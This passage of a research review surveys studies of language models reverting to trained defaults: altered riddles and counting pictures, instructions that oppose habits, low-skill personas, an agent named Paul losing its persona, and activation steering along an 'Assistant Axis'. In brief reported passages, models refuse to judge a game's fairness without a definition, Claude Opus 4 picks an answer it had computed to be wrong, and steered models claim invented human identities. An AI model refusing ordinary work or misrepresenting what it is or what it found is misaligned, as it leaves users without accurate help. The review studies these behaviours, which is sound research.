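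People showed the opposite pattern, scoring 50.5% on the real riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones. This comparison is limited because the researchers left out answers from people who already knew the riddle, but could not do the same for the models, which had probably seen most of the riddles in training. Some of the altered riddles are also odd questions in themselves, such as how many bananas you can eat if your stomach is full, though the researchers accepted unexpected answers if they made logical sense.

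Most of the effect remains in recent models that answer without extended reasoning. Their accuracy fell by an average of 34 percentage points in the riddle test and 42 in *CounterCount* when the question or picture was altered, although Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss on riddles was much smaller. There is less evidence about models that reason first. When Alzahrani and colleagues turned on extended reasoning for four open models, accuracy on altered pictures rose by only 3.8 points. Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026 with reasoning turned on.

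### Recognition, not strangeness

An altered riddle is almost identical to text that is common in training, and this resemblance seems to cause these errors. They therefore don't fit the idea that models return to their defaults as inputs become less familiar. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of every real riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

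The picture tests also suggest that strangeness does not push models toward their usual answers. If it did, models should have given those answers more often when pictures were made less like the photographs in training. Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds from their altered pictures, which should have made them less like those photographs, but average accuracy rose from 17.1% to 38.1% and the share of usual answers fell from 75.7% to 35.1%. Other errors rose from about 7% to 27%, so losing the usual answer did not always lead to the right one. When Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the parts to be counted, accuracy rose by 4.3 points.

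The prior still matters in these cases, but recognition triggers it. A developer should therefore expect this kind of error on inputs that closely resemble something famous, and may not find it by testing with inputs that are strange in every respect.

### Did the model miss the change?

A model that counts four legs on a five-legged puma may have failed to detect the fifth leg. It may instead have detected the leg but treated it as a mistake in the picture, as a reader might silently correct a typo. Or it may have detected the leg and treated it as real, but the usual answer outweighed that information. All three explanations predict the same wrong answer, so researchers need other evidence to tell them apart.

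Poor vision explains some of the errors. Vo and colleagues found that models counted the parts of car logos correctly 0.4% of the time, compared with 17.6% for the logos on shoes, which usually take up more of the picture. In *CounterCount*, accuracy fell from 69% when the right answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more. If poor vision were the only cause, the wrong answers would vary, but 77% of the errors in that test were the usual number. Vo and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the output of models' vision components, and it counted legs with 95.26% accuracy. That output therefore contained the information needed to count the legs, though the information may not have reached the part of the model that writes the answer.

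Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, traced the information through the layers of a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL 3B. They used 197 pairs of pictures from Vo and colleagues' test, and the model answered 138 of the originals correctly but only six of the altered pictures. They trained a probe at each layer to read the number from the model's activations. In 49.8% of the cases where the model gave the usual answer to an altered picture, a probe in the middle layers favoured the true number before later layers shifted toward the usual one. For a 7B version of the model, the figure was 62.5%. So in roughly half of the errors, the right number was present and then lost. In the others, the model may not have detected the change.

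Probes can detect information that the model doesn't use, so Zhou and colleagues ran the 3B model on an original picture and replaced its activations at one layer with those from the altered version. Replacements in the early and middle layers had little effect on the answer, but from layer 27 of 36 they clearly moved it toward the true number in the altered picture. Even in the last layer, the average shift in log odds was only 0.30, which multiplies the odds of the true number over the usual one by about 1.35. That would not overcome odds of even 2 to 1 in favour of the usual number.

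### Did the model treat the change as a mistake?

Some reasoning models explicitly dismiss the altered detail. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave models the Fibonacci puzzle about a pair of rabbits that multiplies each month, but stated that the rabbits were permanently infertile. One model interpreted this as temporarily infertile and solved the usual puzzle. Another was told that a problem was not the Tower of Hanoi, a well-known puzzle with discs and pegs, and treated that statement as a typing error.

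If this were the main cause, assuring models that there is no mistake should remove most of the errors. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, tested this on 158 pairs of simple problems in Chinese. In one pair, two cars drive toward each other from cities 300 km apart, and the question is when they will meet. In the altered version, they drive away from each other, so they never meet. On average, the models scored 52 points lower on the altered problems than on the originals. Adding a guarantee that the problems were correct and an instruction to follow their literal meaning reduced the gap only to 47 points.

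The guarantee raised o1's score on altered problems from 29.9% to 41.0%, but DeepSeek-R1's only from 22.7% to 26.3%. It also made some models too literal. Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems fell from 81.9% to 44.4%, and the researchers noticed models refusing to judge whether a game was fair without a definition of fairness.

A similar warning had little effect in *CounterCount*. Telling models that some pictures were altered, and that they should count only what they saw, raised accuracy from 49.5% to 53.8%. Only a small part of the errors therefore seems to come from models taking the change for a mistake, unless they also disregard the warning.

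### Noticing the change and still getting it wrong

Jang and colleagues measured whether a solution reflected a change to the puzzle separately from whether its answer was correct. They used another language model to judge from the first 15 paragraphs of each solution whether it reflected the altered conditions, then calculated accuracy only for the solutions that did. On altered puzzles, Qwen3-235B's reasoning reflected the conditions 97% of the time, but only 38% of those solutions were correct. With extended reasoning turned off, its solutions reflected the conditions less often (86%), but 74% of those were correct.

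Missing the change can't explain most of this model's errors. But the model may have noticed the change and then dismissed it, since the measure can still count such a solution as having taken in the condition. The researchers therefore tried three hints on a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, telling it that the problem contained no typing errors and that it must follow the instructions. On altered competition mathematics problems, accuracy among solutions that had taken in the conditions rose from 33% to between 38% and 45%. On the original problems it was 75%. The altered conditions may have made some problems harder, but much of the remaining gap is probably due to the model falling back on the familiar solution.

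Extended reasoning did not harm every model this much. On the puzzles, it lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy from 80% to 66%, measured in the same way, but made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Shortening the reasoning is not a general remedy. When Jang and colleagues limited Qwen3-32B to a few reasoning tokens, its accuracy on the altered mathematics problems rose from 33% to 54%, but its accuracy on the originals fell from 75% to 31%.

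## Instructions that go against a model's habits

A model can also fall back on its default when the prompt explicitly asks for something else. For example, an assistant may write a bulleted list when a user has asked for advice without bullet points. One such failure is weak evidence that the default is responsible, because models break instructions of every kind. If defaults do cause these failures, models should break instructions that oppose their defaults more often than other instructions.

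Researchers can show that an instruction changed a model's output only if the instruction is an against-prior rule, meaning it asks for something the model would not do unprompted. A model that would have written plain paragraphs anyway will satisfy "no bullet points" even if the instruction has no effect.

### Reversing the conventions of post-training

The sample answers that developers use in post-training are usually correct, well spelled and neatly laid out, and sample code usually has comments. For *Inverse IFEval*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) wrote instructions that reverse such conventions, producing 1,012 questions of eight types, half in English and half in Chinese.

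In one type of task, the model gets ten easy questions, such as which planet is the largest in the solar system, and must get only five right. In another, it must write working code without comments. In a third, it must answer from a passage that attributes *The Hound of the Baskervilles* to H.G. Wells, without correcting the error.

OpenAI's o3, on its high reasoning setting, had the best English score, 75.66 out of 100. Qwen3-235B scored 54.22 in the version that reasons before answering and 40.28 in the version that does not. The version without reasoning ranked fifth on IFEval, an established test of following ordinary instructions, but fifteenth on this test.

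Some of the failures look like reversion. Doubao 1.6, a ByteDance model, was asked to answer only one of five questions correctly but got all five right. Other failures have a different cause, as when Claude Opus 4 was asked to put exactly three typos in a sentence and put in four. Its default is to make none, so this was a counting mistake rather than reversion.

The models could usually produce what the instructions asked for. When the researchers drew 32 answers to each question and kept the best, four of the five models they tried scored close to 90 or higher. However, the researchers inferred the models' habits from how developers write sample answers, and did not measure what each model does without the instruction. The test also has no ordinary instructions of similar difficulty for comparison, so a low score could have causes other than a conflict with the model's habits.

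### Measuring defaults by withholding the rule

*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) measured defaults more directly. It tested coding agents, which read files, edit code and run commands over several exchanges with a user. Developers give these agents many standing rules, such as writing a short summary at the end of a task or leaving no cache files behind. Each of 12 models attempted 60 coding tasks three times, with 25 to 35 rules per task.

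To find the default for a rule, the researchers withheld it and ran the tasks on nine models. If at least five of the nine agreed, that behaviour counted as the default. A rule that opposed it was against-prior, a rule that matched it was aligned, and the remaining rules were neutral. The study then compares two scores:

accuracy = |S| / |E|

against-prior accuracy = |S ∩ P| / |E ∩ P|

E is the set of all pass-or-fail verdicts on a model, S is the set of verdicts in which it passed, and P is the set of verdicts on against-prior rules. The symbol ∩ means "in both sets". A model that passed in 800 of 1,000 verdicts, including 370 of the 500 on against-prior rules, would score 80% overall and 74% on against-prior rules. A rule does not count when the task gave the agent no occasion to follow or break it.

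| Model | All rules (%) | Against-prior rules (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.9 | 78.6 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1 | 77.0 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.5 | 78.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.0 | 71.9 | 7.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.8 | 75.2 | 3.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max | 76.7 | 71.7 | 5.1 |
| Hy3 | 76.2 | 70.8 | 5.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 76.1 | 70.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4 | 69.8 | 5.6 |
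| MiniMax M2.7 | 73.6 | 67.7 | 5.9 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 73.6 | 66.1 | 7.4 |
| StepFun 3.5 | 72.1 | 66.2 | 5.9 |

Every model scored lower on against-prior rules than on all rules combined, by 5.8 points on average. The combined score includes the against-prior rules, which account for 19,449 of the 37,616 verdicts, so the average gap between against-prior rules and the rest is larger, at about 12 points. Models followed roughly 72% of the against-prior rules and 84% of the others.

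Most models would have broken these rules without the instruction, but with it they followed about seven in ten of them, so their defaults were far from decisive.

The gap also doesn't show that instructions work less well when they oppose a default. Suppose that any instruction takes effect 70% of the time, and that otherwise the model does what it would have done anyway. If that default behaviour happens to satisfy against-prior rules 10% of the time and other rules 50% of the time, the model will pass 73% of the against-prior rules (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1) and 85% of the others (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5). These illustrative rates produce a 12-point gap even though the instructions work equally well in both cases.

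In this example, the default is what the model does when an instruction fails. A developer who knows the default could use it to predict how a customised agent will go wrong. The example alone does not show that a strong default makes an instruction more likely to fail.

### Labels, judges and training data

Huang and colleagues measured only some of the defaults. Of the against-prior verdicts, 44.1% concern rules labelled from runs with the rule withheld, 46.5% concern rules that people had labelled earlier, and the rest concern rules whose labels are of unknown origin. Hand labelling does not seem to have created the gap. It averaged 11.8 points when the researchers used only labels they could trace to the runs without the rule, and 10.2 points when they required seven of the nine models to agree.

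A measured default is what most of the nine models used for the labelling did, and a particular agent may behave differently. Seven of the 12 tested models were not among the nine. The average gap was 5.6 points for those seven and 6.1 for the other five, so the choice of labelling models probably made little difference.

The choice of judge is a larger source of uncertainty. GPT-5.2 took part in about 87% of the verdicts. When the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 rejudge a sample, both models reached a clear verdict in 116 cases but agreed in only 62.1% of them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.16. With another judge, the percentages in the table could be quite different.

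The evidence that the gap exists is stronger than the evidence for its size. For 5,013 verdicts, a program checked the rule without help from a language model, for instance by searching for a pattern in the code. The average gap on these verdicts was 13.1 points, and again every model had one. This larger figure is not necessarily a better estimate, because some kinds of rule are much easier for a program to check than others.

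Huang and colleagues make no claim about how training produced the defaults. In one of their examples, an agent wrote an extra documentation file despite a rule against it. Sample answers in post-training may have included such files, but an explanation was also a natural response to the task. The example therefore doesn't show that the agent fell back on what was most common in training.

### Harder rules or stronger habits

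Against-prior rules may also be harder to follow in themselves. An agent can obey a ban on cache files by leaving them out, but it has to do extra work to obey a rule that requires a summary. This difference explains little in *Harness-IF*, where agents broke 23.8% of the rules that demanded something and 20.8% of those that set a limit or a ban. Other differences clearly matter, because the rules in the user's message were all against-prior, yet agents followed only 54.5% of them, far below the average for against-prior rules.

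The subject of a rule seems to matter too. Rules about the form and content of output were the hardest group in *Harness-IF*, at 70.9%. *MultiVerse* (2026), which tested newer agents, also found high violation rates for rules about what to say and how to format it. However, GPT-6 Astra broke only 1.1% of the rules about when to ask for clarification and when to proceed. These rates come from deliberately difficult cases, since for some tasks annotators kept adding instructions until a reference model failed.

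Keeping the task the same and reversing the instruction controls better for difficulty. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, asked Qwen3.5 models to choose a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, report the opposite of a text's sentiment, or double the answer to a sum. They counted only items that the model got right under the normal instruction. The table shows the percentage of these items on which the models still gave the normal answer, for one dataset of each type of task.

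| Model size (parameters) | Choose a wrong option | Report the opposite sentiment | Double the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 95.7 | 95.7 | 60.7 |
| 2 billion | 98.0 | 89.8 | 21.5 |
| 4 billion | 80.7 | 29.5 | 19.9 |
| 9 billion | 25.1 | 20.0 | 5.2 |
| 27 billion | 4.2 | 2.7 | 17.7 |

Difficulty can't explain the multiple-choice result. Three of the four options were wrong, so a model that picked letters at random would have followed the instruction 75% of the time. The smallest model followed it about 4% of the time, so it must have identified the right answers and given them despite the instruction.

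The largest model almost always followed the same instruction, so this kind of reversion can nearly disappear as models grow. The exception is doubling, where the 27-billion-parameter model did worse than the 9-billion-parameter model. The instruction's wording also strongly affected the mid-sized models. On sentences from financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model gave the normal answer 57% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 47 points across three phrasings of the instruction. All these results come from one model family with reasoning turned off.

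In *ReFormBench*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured each model's own defaults instead of borrowing them. They asked ten models 910 questions without formatting requirements and recorded which of 66 features, such as headings or a closing offer of help, each reply contained. They then added formatting requirements, three at a time, to make 5,000 instructions. A ban on bullet points, for example, opposes a model's default if its original reply contained them and agrees with it otherwise.

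The main score counts a correction only if the model makes it in every version of the question that calls for it. It averages the success rates for one, two and three corrections at a time. Scores ranged from 34.0% for Qwen3-235B to 64.7% for Kimi K3. They are low partly because the counting is strict. Kimi K3 succeeded 80.2% of the time with single corrections and 50.0% with sets of three, close to the 52% expected if each correction succeeded independently 80.2% of the time. The scores are also lower because Gao and colleagues discarded the easiest instructions.

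A separate test on Qwen3.6-27B compared requirements that oppose the model's default behaviour with requirements that agree with it. Given one requirement at a time, the model met 86.8% of those that opposed the default and 91.3% of those that agreed with it. This 4.5-point gap is smaller than the 12-point gap in *Harness-IF*, perhaps because the model was less likely to meet a requirement by coincidence. Even a requirement that agreed with the default could specify details, such as the number and names of the headings, that the model would not have produced by chance.

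When the model had to meet three requirements in one reply, its success rate fell by 2.8 points for requirements that went against its habits and 4.0 points for the others. If heavier demands pushed a model back to its defaults, the drop should have been larger for the requirements that opposed them. The result counts against reversion under this kind of pressure, though it covers only one model and compares three separate replies with a single one.

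### How failure depends on the strength of the default

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, varied how strong the default was. The prompts asked Qwen2.5 7B for one-word answers, such as the capital of France, and forbade the obvious word. Rana first measured P₀, the probability that the model would use the word without the ban. Across 2,500 prompts with 16 sampled answers each, the chance of breaking the ban roughly followed this curve:

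p = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 · P₀)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The chance of a violation rises from 5% when P₀ is 0 to 45% when P₀ is 1. Stronger defaults led to more failures, though individual prompts varied widely around the curve.

This rise could have two causes. A strong default might outweigh the ban, as the odds formula suggests. Or the ban might fail to take effect in a fairly constant share of cases, and in those cases the model would use the forbidden word as often as it normally does.

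The averages fit the second explanation better. For prompts with P₀ around 50%, the model broke the ban in 21% of samples. If the ban reduced the odds by the same factor for every prompt, the model would break it in about 78% of samples in the group with the strongest defaults, where P₀ averaged roughly 93%. It actually broke the ban in 44% of samples in that group.

In the strongest group, the ban lowered the probability of the word by an average of 0.90 when the model's most likely answer obeyed the ban, but by only 0.19 when it did not. Rana sorted the prompts by their outcome, so some of this contrast is inevitable, and averages can hide differences between prompts. Still, the ban often seems to have worked either almost fully or hardly at all.

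Rana traced the difference to the model's last layers, which is also where correct and wrong-language replies diverged in Llama 3. Runs that obeyed the ban and runs that broke it looked alike until about layer 22 of 28. Rana then took prompts where the ban had worked and replaced the final layer's activations with those from a run without the ban. This raised the probability of the forbidden word by 0.38, which shows that the ban worked through the late activations.

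Some failures did not come from the default. In 27% of failures, the ban made the forbidden word more likely, compared with 13% of successes. This happened most often with words the model would rarely have used otherwise. In those cases, the ban probably made the word easier to repeat by putting it in the model's context, which is closer to copying than to falling back on a default.

### When two instructions conflict

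An instruction's strength also depends on where it appears. A coding agent receives rules from the system prompt, project files, the user, and descriptions of its tools and skills (reusable sets of instructions for particular jobs). In a pilot study for *Harness-IF*, Huang and colleagues put two incompatible style rules in different places and recorded which one the agent followed. They then swapped the rules to separate the effect of placement from the effect of one rule being closer to the agent's default.

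The pilot used nine older models and four pairs of rules, and 889 runs had a clear winner. The researchers ranked the five places for each model, with 1 as the strongest. The system prompt, project files and the user's message tied with an average rank of 2.22. Tool descriptions came next at 3.78 and skill descriptions last at 4.56.

The user's message tied with the system prompt and project files even though it came at the end of the prompt, which suggests that an instruction's source, as well as its position, affects whether models follow it. But the evidence is limited to four pairs of style rules, and only six of the nine models individually showed the full order.

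A rule that loses a conflict may still be followed reliably when nothing contradicts it. In the main study, agents followed 78.6% of the rules in skill descriptions and 73.6% of those in system prompts. The two sets of rules were different, so the percentages do not show that skill descriptions are the better place for a rule.

### Playing a student who is bad at mathematics

A persona can require a change in ability as well as in style. For example, a teacher might want a simulated classmate who makes mistakes for students to find. *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?* (Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested models from 2024 and earlier on 100 school word problems. The prompt described a student who miscalculates, second-guesses themselves and counts on their fingers, and instructed the model to make realistic mistakes.

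The researchers then asked each model to check whether its answer fitted the persona and to revise it. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers.

| Model | No persona | Low-skill persona | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0 | 74.0 | 27.0 |
| GPT-4o | 97.6 | 79.3 | 74.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96.6 | 92.0 | 90.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.6 | 79.3 | 49.7 |
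| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.7 | 75.0 | 75.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0 | 46.3 | 46.0 |

Claude's 74% may be reasonable, since the prompt set no target score and a weak student still gets some questions right. o1's 99% is much harder to defend. o1 did change its manner, and GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated the contrast between its strong and weak students 2.7 out of 3. But o1 often staged a mistake, noticed it and reached the correct answer. Senthil Kumar and colleagues suggest that training had taught models to reflect on and correct their mistakes.

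The persona therefore changed the style of o1's working but not its final answer. When asked to revise, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made its answer fit the persona too, so it had been able to play a weaker student than it did at first.

Copying from the prompt does not explain these results well. The researchers also added a worked example in which a weak student reaches a wrong answer. Models that copied it should have become less accurate. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy did fall, to 68.6%, but Claude's rose from 74.0% to 93.3%. Claude also became more accurate when the persona included a racial background, scoring between 88% and 90%.

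### What reasoning changes

In *Inverse IFEval*, reasoning usually helped models override their habits, though the persona results might suggest that it makes this harder. When Qwen3-235B had to give some wrong answers on purpose, it scored 58.4 with reasoning and 21.9 without it. The two versions of this model had separate post-training, which may account for some of the difference. Doubao 1.6 is a better comparison because users can turn its reasoning on or off, and it also scored higher with reasoning on.

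Reasoning also helps models avoid particular words. *Don't Say It!* (2026) used the party game Taboo, in which players describe a word without saying it or certain related words. Without reasoning, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b avoided the forbidden words 24.7% of the time when it was not told what they were, and 72.2% of the time when it was. With reasoning and the instruction, it avoided them 97.4% of the time. The instruction had a large effect by itself, and reasoning removed most of the remaining failures.

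One explanation is that reasoning lets a model compare a planned answer with the instruction before giving it. Gao and colleagues found some support for this in *ReFormBench*. They told Qwen3.5-9B, which was already reasoning, to list the requirements, plan the layout, leave out unrequested content and check its reply, and its correction score rose from 40.3% to 46.1%. The advice covered several steps, so the gain may not have come from the checking.

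The main exception in *Inverse IFEval* is a type of question that contains a mistake. In one example, two workshops assemble 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the model must choose how many they make in 20 days. The answer is 1,520, but the options run from 1,516 to 1,519, so the model should point out that none is correct. On such questions in English, Qwen3-235B scored 5.93 with reasoning and 34.81 without it. In Chinese, the scores were 17.04 and 45.19.

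In one sample answer, Claude Opus 4 had to find the weight of an empty cup. It correctly worked out 75 grams and noticed that this was not among the options. It still followed the usual form of a multiple-choice test and picked one of them, choosing 45 grams as "a reasonable middle value".

These questions differ from the others because the prompt doesn't tell the model to object. Careful reasoning could strengthen the habit, since a model that checks its answer against the prompt will find a request to choose an option. But this does not happen in every reasoning model. In English, o3-mini scored 62.6 on these questions and GPT-OSS-120B scored 65.9, so the result probably depends on how developers trained each model to reason.

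## Assigned characters and the default assistant

A persona affects everything a model writes throughout a conversation, so the default has many chances to return. Two studies from 2026 looked at how models move between the default assistant and other characters, with seemingly opposite results. In one, an agent named Paul went back to identifying itself as Claude. In the other, models without an assigned persona moved away from the default assistant, toward behaviour that was not obviously dominant in their training.

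### How Paul became Claude

Paul was a personal agent that ran continuously on Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, and talked with its user through Discord. Regular automatic messages, called heartbeats, prompted it to check whether anything needed attention. In February 2026, after a series of heartbeats, the user sent an ordinary greeting. The agent referred to Paul as someone else and denied that it could send messages on Discord. The user replied, "I'm reading you on Discord, mate", and the agent went back to talking as Paul.

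Fraile Navarro (2026) first suspected in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* that the repeated heartbeats had crowded out the persona, which would have been a case of context anchoring. To test this, Fraile Navarro recreated the conversation, including an exact replay of the original, but kept the persona in the system prompt on every turn. The agent did not fail in any of 46 tests.

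The cause was a software fault. Paul ran on a harness, software that runs a model as an agent. A relay program passed the persona to the harness when a session started but not when one resumed. In a reconstruction, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters on the first turn to 27,478 on the second. The missing text contained the persona, the heartbeat instructions and information about the chat channel. The model could still read the earlier conversation, but its system prompt no longer assigned it the character of Paul.

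Fraile Navarro then reproduced the fault in 40 sessions and kept the persona in place in 20 others. Each session had one to 15 heartbeats, followed by the user's original greeting. The agent failed if it treated Paul as someone else, did not recognise the channel, or included the fixed acknowledgement meant for heartbeats in its reply.

| Heartbeats before the greeting | Any failure, persona present | Any failure, persona missing | Identity failure, persona missing | Reply was only the heartbeat acknowledgement, persona missing |
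|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 5 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| 3 | 0 of 5 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 7 | 0 of 5 | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 15 | 0 of 5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

In total, the agent failed in 37 of the 40 sessions without the persona and in none of the 20 with it. All ten sessions with one heartbeat failed, and further heartbeats did not steadily increase the failures. This counts against a gradual crowding out, although the failure rate could hardly have risen any further.

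Only some of these failures look like a return to the default assistant, which would normally greet the user back. An agent that answers a greeting with a heartbeat acknowledgement is probably continuing the pattern of the conversation. But if it were simply copying, replies containing only the acknowledgement should have become more common with more heartbeats, and they became rarer. The scoring also makes the two kinds of failure hard to separate. After one heartbeat, five of the ten replies were only the acknowledgement, so at least three of the eight identity failures must have been other replies that did not mention Paul.

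Fraile Navarro restored the persona in time for the greeting in ten sessions, and this prevented the failure in all of them. Restoring it without the line that named Discord as the channel prevented the failure in ten more, so the agent had not failed just because it lacked that line. In another five sessions, the agent treated Paul as someone else while the persona was missing, then spoke as Paul again on the next turn, once the persona was back.

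Losing the persona from the system prompt did not always cause a visible failure. In 20 sessions, Fraile Navarro replaced the heartbeats with a conversation in which a person talked with Paul at some length, then removed the persona. None of these agents treated Paul as someone else. The conversation apparently contained enough evidence of the persona to sustain it for at least one more turn. However, the heartbeats were automatic and also contained little about Paul, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences.

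### Represented and enacted identity

Fraile Navarro distinguishes represented personas from enacted ones. A persona is represented if the model's context contains information about it, and enacted if the model speaks as that character when it uses the word "I". After the software fault, Paul was still represented in the conversation history, but the agent often no longer enacted him.

The difference can be hard to notice. When the greeting did not include the name Paul, none of ten agents without the persona showed a visible identity failure. But all ten identified themselves as Claude when Fraile Navarro asked them directly who they were, so using the name had only exposed the change.

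The user's correction was also less effective than it had first seemed. In the experiments, telling the agent that it was on Discord restored normal conversation in only 13 of 37 failed sessions. In one of the remaining sessions, the agent dismissed the correction as part of a conversation between the user and Paul, which it said was "not for me".

Fraile Navarro asked 18 agents that had returned to normal conversation, "who am I talking to right now?" Thirteen answered as Claude and did not accept Paul as their identity, four answered as Claude but described Paul as a label or role, and one answered as Paul. All 17 agents that had kept the Paul persona in their system prompt answered as Paul and named the model they ran on.

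The 1 in 18 and 17 in 17 figures come from a scoring scheme that Fraile Navarro devised after seeing the answers. Under the original scheme, coders disagreed about how to score replies that named both Paul and the model, and individual coders counted between six and all 17 of the replies in the second group as Paul. Every coder still found a clear difference between the two groups, so the new scheme mainly changes the size of that difference.

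How much this matters in practice depends on what else changes. Paul was running on Claude, so "I'm Claude" is true, and an agent might say it while still doing its job. But users could also lose messages. The original software deleted any reply that contained only heartbeat acknowledgements, so nine of the 37 failed replies would never have reached the user. It would have delivered the other 28, but with an acknowledgement removed from the end of 19 of them, and that acknowledgement was the clearest sign that something was wrong.

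### Did the prompt supply the fallback?

Fraile Navarro notes that the agents reverted to the model's default identity, "I'm Claude, an AI assistant", and suggests that the persona serves to keep the agent away from its trained default. This is the simplest reading, but after the persona disappeared, the system prompt still contained 27,478 characters of instructions from the harness, which in these experiments was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

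Those instructions probably identified the model as Claude, which would put the fallback identity in the system prompt as well as in the training. *Claude Code System Prompt*, a copy that a developer captured in December 2025, names the Claude model in use and refers to what it can do "as Claude Code". An unofficial page called *Claude Code* reproduces a version from 20 February 2026, the month of the incident, that includes the sentence "You are a Claude agent". Paul's harness may have used a prompt that differed from both copies.

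The conversation history therefore supported Paul, while both training and the system prompt supported Claude. The system prompt alone may have been enough. Anthropic's developer documentation page *modifying system prompts* says that Claude gives slightly less weight to an instruction in a user message than to the same instruction in the system prompt.

The wording of the answers slightly supports a role for training. Fraile Navarro reports that the agents called themselves an AI assistant, although the captured prompts describe a command-line tool for software engineering. A better test would replace the harness's prompt with one that gives the agent a third name, such as Harbor. After losing the persona, an agent that still called itself Claude would probably be drawing on its training, while one that called itself Harbor would probably be drawing on the remaining prompt. The test would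 be easy to run because developers can already replace Claude Code's instructions with their own.

Judged by the four questions set out at the start, Paul is a weaker case of reversion than he first appears. Nobody measured what the model called itself without any system prompt, and copying from the prompt could explain the result. The failure came from removing an instruction, not from an unusual input that made the model disregard one. Fraile Navarro tested only one model on one harness, so the result may not hold for others.

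Three months later, someone else independently reported the same fault, with resumed sessions running as generic Claude. The developers of OpenClaw, the agent software that Paul used, changed it to supply the persona on every turn by default. Anthropic has also changed Claude Code, which now records the system prompt at the start of a session and reuses it when the session resumes. That record lasts only until the software compacts the session (shortens its history to save space), so a relay program that still omits the persona on resumed turns might lose it later instead of immediately.

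Anthropic also advises developers whose agent has a different identity to write their own system prompt instead of adding to Claude Code's. This would at least remove a competing identity from the prompt.

### Measuring distance from the assistant

Paul's case doesn't show how firmly a model keeps to the default assistant character when nobody has assigned it another. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Assistant Axis*, using three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They looked for a direction in each model's activations that shows how close the model is to its default character.

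They found this direction as follows.

1. They drew up a list of 275 roles, including consultants, gamers, ghosts and hives, and five system prompts for each role.
2. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. One question asked how the model viewed people who take credit for others' work.
3. Another model judged how fully each answer played the role, and the researchers discarded the answers that did not play it.
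4. They averaged the model's activations over the remaining answers to get a vector for each role.
5. They did the same for the default assistant, using no system prompt or a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself".

The Assistant Axis is the difference between two averages:

v = a − r

Here a is the average activation of the default assistant, and r is the average of the vectors for the roles the model played fully. Projecting any later activation onto v gives a number that is higher when the model is more like its default assistant.

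One could calculate such a difference for any two sets of answers, so the axis might have had no special importance. To check this, Lu and colleagues looked for the direction along which the role vectors varied most, without specifying which one was the assistant. In all three models, reviewers, consultants and similar roles were at one end of this direction, and bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters were at the other. The default assistant was 3% of the full range from one end. This direction was similar to the Assistant Axis, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 in the middle layer (1 would mean identical directions).

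A model's position on the axis shows how far it is from the assistant but not which character it resembles. An angel and a demon, for instance, were about equally far from the assistant. The other end of the axis is an average of many characters, so it depends on which 275 roles the researchers chose.

### What base models already contain

Post-training produces the default assistant, but the assistant seems to draw on characters that models learn in pretraining. Lu and colleagues took the axis from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base versions. Base models do not answer questions reliably, so the researchers had them complete openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as".

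Steering toward the assistant made both base models more likely to describe supportive or professional work, such as that of a therapist or consultant, and less likely to describe a spiritual or religious purpose. They also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. These models had not been trained to be an AI assistant, so the axis must have had some of its meaning before post-training. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis comes mainly from helpful human characters learned in pretraining, and that post-training adds other associations, such as being an AI.

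A second comparison supports this less strongly. The researchers fed the post-trained Gemma's role-play answers into its base version and calculated the role vectors again. Each role's vector was almost the same in both versions, with a similarity above 0.99. Both versions processed the same text, which could account for much of this similarity.

These results make it harder to separate the pretraining majority from the post-training majority. The assistant appears to be a mixture of characters that already existed in the base model, and post-training made that mixture the default. But they do not show that helpful professionals were the most common characters in pretraining text.

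### Steering models away from the assistant

Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis affects behaviour by giving models roles close to the assistant, such as economist or debugger, and asking questions such as "Where did you come from?" Without steering, the models usually took on these roles while still identifying themselves as AI. Qwen, told it was an economist, answered that Alibaba's Tongyi Lab had developed it.

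With some steering away from the assistant, Qwen claimed to have been born in São Paulo. In the role of a debugger, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years of experience. Steering made all three models more likely to take on a new identity. Qwen mostly invented human lives, Gemma more often took on nonhuman characters, and Llama was evenly split between the two.

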